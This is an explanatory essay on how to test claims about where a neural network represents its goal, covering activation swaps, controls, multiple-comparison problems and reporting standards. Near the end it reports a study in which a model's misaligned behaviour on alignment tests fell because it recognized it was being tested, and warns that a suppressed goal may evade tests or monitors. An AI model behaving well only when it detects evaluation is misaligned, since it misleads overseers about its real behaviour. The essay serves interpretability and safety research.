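
A testable claim about where an objective sits specifies the variable, the units, the site, the inputs and how much of the effect the site accounts for. "The goal is in layer 3" is too vague to test because it omits most of these.

The variable is the easiest part of the claim to get wrong. In the coin game, the direction might represent which prize to pursue, or only the colour of the light, which later layers then convert into a goal. A direction for colour would pass every test so far. To tell these apart, the researcher could train the network to respond to written words as well as lights. A direction for the goal should then still work when the source uses a word and the base uses a light, but a direction for colour should not.

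Many networks have no such light and only ever pursue one goal, so no ordinary input produces a different value to swap in. A researcher could train a second network from the same starting weights on another goal and swap activations between the two, after checking that both represent the same things along the same directions. If the goal is built into the weights, as it may be in the Sokoban network, the claim must be about weights, and testing it requires swapping weights.

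*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also recommends treating the choice of units as a hypothesis to test. A researcher who finds a neuron that tracks the goal should check whether the other neurons carry the same information without it, and one who finds a subspace should check whether a few neurons are enough to carry the same information. The paper cites a study of the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded after the researchers excluded every neuron that was selective on its own.

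Researchers should settle these choices before the final test. Suppose someone tests 40 sites, none of which has any effect, each at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false discovery is 87%. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) avoids this problem by never choosing a site based on whether an intervention worked there. It uses separate sets of examples to build the method, fix the remaining choices and run the final test, which happens only once.

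### Changing the goal and leaving the skills

After a successful swap, the player should head for the coin and still climb ladders and jump over pits as well as before. If its skills suffer, the researcher may have damaged a planning computation, and a player that can no longer reach the gem could be mistaken for one that no longer has it as a goal. The researcher can compare the player's behavior with ordinary red-light runs, where the network pursues the same goal without interference.

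The swap should also work in new settings, such as larger levels with unfamiliar obstacles. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that a component can pass several other tests but fail this one. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five attention heads severely damaged answers on adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage, and a classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads. On their own, these results look like good evidence that the leading head selects the operation.

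Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt, so the effect was not specific to addition. The head seems to carry general context that the model needs. Across the three models and five kinds of calculation, Quirke ran the full comparison in about 8 of 15 combinations and found no head that transferred an operation cleanly. The method did recover a transferable state in other settings where one was known to exist, although in a small network trained for the purpose it did so in only one of three training runs.

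Removing a direction tests whether the network needs it to pursue its objective. In the coin game, setting the direction to the midpoint between its "gem" and "coin" values should end the pursuit of both prizes without affecting the player's ability to move. The test again needs levels with the coin on the left, because a network without a goal might drift right and reach the coin by accident. If the pursuit continues, other sites may be compensating, as in the self-repair experiments, and the researcher has to remove them along with the direction.

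### Swapping everything except the site

A site can control the goal in one test and still not be the only place that holds it. To check, the researcher runs the same level under a blue light and a red light, then copies the layer's activations from the red run into the blue run everywhere except at the chosen site. If the site alone determines the goal, the player should still go for the gem, which is its goal under the blue light.

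The table shows the results of copying values from a red-light run into a blue-light run. The "backup" stands for any other part of the layer that represents the goal.

| How the network chooses the coin | Only the site comes from the red run | Everything else comes from the red run |
|---|---|---|
| The site indicates the coin | Coin | Gem |
| The site or the backup indicates the coin | Coin | Coin |
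| Both indicate the coin | Gem | Gem |
| The backup indicates the coin, and the site has no role | Gem | Coin |

Swapping only the site sends the player to the coin whether the site works alone or has a backup, but swapping everything except the site distinguishes the two cases. Giving the blue run everything but the site from the red run produces the same layer state as giving the red run only the site from the blue run, so researchers who swap the site in both directions have already run this test, provided they report each direction separately. Averaging the two would give a site with a backup a score of 50%, without showing that the swap works in one direction and fails in the other.

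Hu and colleagues describe a similar comparison in neuroscience, involving a region that prepares movements and exists in both halves of the mouse brain. When researchers briefly silenced the region on one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which an experiment on one side alone could not have shown.

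### Controls that match the claim

A learned swap needs several comparisons, each to catch a different mistake. Comparing it with whole-state patching, as in *Whose Effect Is It?*, shows how much of the effect comes from the choice of direction. In the coin game, this comparison requires pairs that show the same level under different lights, because replacing the whole state would otherwise also bring in the source level's layout.

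Random directions are a popular control, but they can be too easy to beat. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. The study then tested whether the models used the expert's choice again when they explained their answers, although the explanations rarely mentioned it.

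In one model, a direction for the option the expert had named fitted the data closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). In all three repetitions, intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. But Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted a direction by the same procedure, and intervening on that direction produced 61–76% of that effect. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from the fitting procedure or the site, not from information about which option the expert had named. In the coin game, the matching control is a direction that DAS learns from shuffled "gem" and "coin" labels.

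Directions of equal length can also produce changes of very different sizes, because activations vary more along some directions than others. A fourth model in the same study passed one of the tests, but the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts. Researchers should report how much their interventions and controls changed the activations.

A claim about location also requires a comparison with random sites. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined attention heads that an earlier method had identified as the location of truthfulness. A simple intervention worked much better on those heads than on 16 random ones. But when the researchers optimized the intervention separately for each set, the random heads often worked just as well, so the success of an optimized edit at the chosen heads was not evidence that truthfulness was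 located there.

Running a method on an untrained network shows what the method reports when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people and found "brain regions" that predicted social emotions. Interpretability methods can similarly produce spurious findings in networks with random weights, so the paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives and quantifying the uncertainty.

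The researcher must also limit the alignment map, since an unrestricted one can match almost any algorithm. Rotations are a sensible default, although non-linear methods did better on several variables in the competition that Arad and colleagues describe. If the researcher can find the goal only with a non-linear map, they should say so and show that the map also works on objects and levels that weren't used to fit it.

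### How concentrated, and in how many networks

An estimate of how many neurons a direction uses is biased upwards when the direction is uncertain. Suppose the true direction is a single neuron in a layer of 1,000, and the estimate gives that neuron a weight of 1 and every other neuron a small random weight. If the random weights have a standard deviation of 0.03, the effective number of neurons is about 3.6 instead of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the effective number is about 93. A goal represented by one neuron can therefore look widely distributed because the researcher used too few examples.

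Refitting the direction on resampled pairs gives a range for the effective number but doesn't remove the bias, because every refit contains errors too. A more direct check is to keep only the largest weights, rescale the direction and see whether the swap still works. If one neuron does as well as all 1,000, the weights on the others were probably noise.

However many pairs the researcher tests, the results apply to only one trained network. A claim about what this kind of training produces needs several networks trained from different random weights. Their results may agree at one level of description and not at another. Hu and colleagues cite work in which algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training and model sizes while the components that carried them out changed. They also cite a study of independently trained sparse autoencoders in which individual features varied but the subspaces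 they covered were reproducible. In the coin game, "neuron 212 represents the goal" may hold for only one network, while "one direction in layer 3 represents the goal" holds for all of them.

### When no compact site turns up

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism that makes a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model change a correct answer when a prompt says that an expert prefers a wrong one. They ran seven patching tests and found no compact site. A scan over layers and token positions found a promising candidate, but the effect didn't persist when they patched the selected sites or tested held-out cases. They stress that this doesn't show that no compact mechanism exists.

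A failed search at particular sites supports only the conclusion "not established", as Eftekharizadeh puts it, because a search can fail for many reasons. The variable may be at a site that nobody tested, or finding it may require a different basis or a non-linear map. A backup may hide the effect of removing the variable. Training may miss a direction that exists, as DAS evidently did with carrying in Gemma 2.

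Swaps that change the goal only in combination would be positive evidence that it is distributed. Suppose ten sites each indicate a prize and the network pursues whichever prize most of them indicate. Swapping any four sites leaves the goal unchanged, and swapping any six changes it. If a single site controlled the goal instead, swapping six would change it only if that site was among them. If the network pursued the coin whenever any site indicated it, one swap would be enough to switch the player from gem to coin, and ten would be needed to switch it back. The joint swap also has to succeed, because otherwise the researcher hasn't shown that these sites represent the goal.

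Arghal and colleagues have evidence of this kind for the target of a goal. They replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations on one grid with its activations on a version of the grid where the goal or the agent had moved. In 456 swaps at a single layer, the model's move never changed. Swapping all the layers at once always changed it. Swapping had no effect in 144 control runs where the best move was the same for both grids, so the changes weren't just a result of disrupting the model.

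They interpret this as consistent with information spread across layers, which is reasonable but not yet firm. They tested three layers individually and all layers together, but nothing in between, so a few adjacent layers might be enough. At one site, they replaced every token of the grid. Doing this at all layers amounts to showing the model the other grid, so success there was almost guaranteed. After a swap at one layer, the model might also recover the original position from tokens they hadn't changed.

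### Calibrating on networks with a known answer

Researchers cannot verify the results of most of these methods because nobody knows the true mechanism in a large network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) adds that the field still lacks standard protocols for evaluating methods that locate components. The alternative is to test the methods on networks built to have a known mechanism.

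*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 such transformers. For 85 of them, the researchers compiled a short program into a transformer's weights, then trained a new transformer to carry out the same steps with more natural-looking weights. The last one follows a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for naming the recipient of an object. Training continued until swapping any aligned part had the predicted effect and swapping any non-aligned part left the output unchanged. The second condition is a version of the test that swaps everything except the site.

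These networks can be hard to build. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied the same training procedure to 30 further candidates and kept only the eight that passed its checks. The networks are also small, and their designers gave each step a definite place. Researchers can use them to test whether a method finds a compact mechanism that exists, but not whether it would wrongly find one in a network that has none. That test also requires networks built with backups or with a goal spread over many sites.

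A failed search is informative if the method has been tested both on networks built with a compact site and on networks built without one. Suppose the method finds a compact site in 19 of 20 networks that have one, and wrongly reports one in 6 of 20 networks that don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds of a compact site by about 3 (95% / 30%), and a negative result divides them by 14 (70% / 5%), so in this example failing to find a site is stronger evidence than finding one. These figures apply to a real network only to the extent that it resembles the built ones, which is hard to establish for a large language model.

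### Calls for a common standard

Several papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions their evidence depends on. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) focuses on identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal conclusion. Causal conclusions from activation patching, for example, require that the tested components account for all the relevant pathways, that patching doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest.

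Lin and Liu want every paper to state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, to name the strategy behind it. They also want the main text to list the assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or a possible refutation for each central one, and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions were false. None of the ten prominent papers they examined had such a section. Five treated a score, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three more did so in part.

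A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated section on assumptions, and found that scores were substituted for assumptions in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how disagreements between the two coders were settled. These counts are weak evidence about how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and the coders of the 30 saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether the main text had a section on assumptions. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the counts, because a reader can't evaluate a swap without knowing whether the researchers considered dormant pathways.

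In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) borrow three terms from causal inference. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. An intervention class is the set of changes the researcher is allowed to make. An equivalence class is the set of hypotheses the evidence can't tell apart. In the coin game, "reach the coin" and "go right" belong to the same equivalence class until someone tests a level with the coin on the left.

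They also sort claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The claim that activations predict refusal is about association. The claim that changing those activations alters how often the model refuses is about intervention. The claim that the model would have refused a particular prompt if its activations had been different is counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, though that figure depends on how you read verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

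By this standard, a successful swap shows that a site is sufficient to change behaviour, but not that it is necessary or unique. Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If removing a site stops the player from reaching the coin, the site may represent the goal, detect coins or control jumping. To establish the role, a researcher has to predict which other quantities should change and which should not. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly judges the evidence in its field claim by claim, and requires claims about mechanism to be about the unmodified model's computation.

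### When a useful intervention is enough

Meeting the full standard takes a lot of work, and some researchers doubt that it is the best use of their time. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed by its progress, and cites self-repair as one reason interventions don't give clean information. It now prefers to judge methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal.

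Its main example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, largely because the model recognized that it was being tested. Researchers computed a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They only partly understood the mechanism, and they didn't need to know whether the model also represented this awareness elsewhere.

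This is a good argument for projects whose success is visible in behaviour. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy but fail at its real purpose. For example, an intervention that seems to make the network pursue coins could pass every test in ordinary levels by making it move right. Google DeepMind warns similarly about its own approach. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. Google DeepMind also says that a core difficulty in the Sonnet project was checking that the new behaviour wasn't a side effect of the intervention. Pragmatic work therefore still needs tests in new settings and specific controls, even when it doesn't need a claim about location.

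How much of the standard a project needs to meet depends on how the result will be used. For steering a model, it may be enough that the intervention works wherever people will use it. Removing a harmful objective requires more evidence, because a model may behave well on the available tests when the goal is only suppressed, when a backup is inactive, or when the model recognizes the tests. Relying on a monitor at one site also requires knowing whether the goal could operate without passing through that site.

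### A model claim

For the coin game, a claim that meets the standard might read as follows, with invented figures:

> In levels where "reach the coin", "reach the gem" and "go right" require different moves, one direction in layer 3 determines which prize this network pursues. Swapping that direction, using only rotations, changed the goal in 94% of 200 new pairs (95% interval 90–97%) and never had a larger effect than swapping the whole layer. Controls with scrambled labels, random sites and untrained networks never exceeded 8%. Swapping the rest of the layer left the goal unchanged in 92% of pairs. With the direction removed, the network stopped pursuing either prize but could still climb and jump. The direction's effective number of neurons is 12 out of 512 (9 to 17 in four other training runs). The claim does not cover levels with a third prize.
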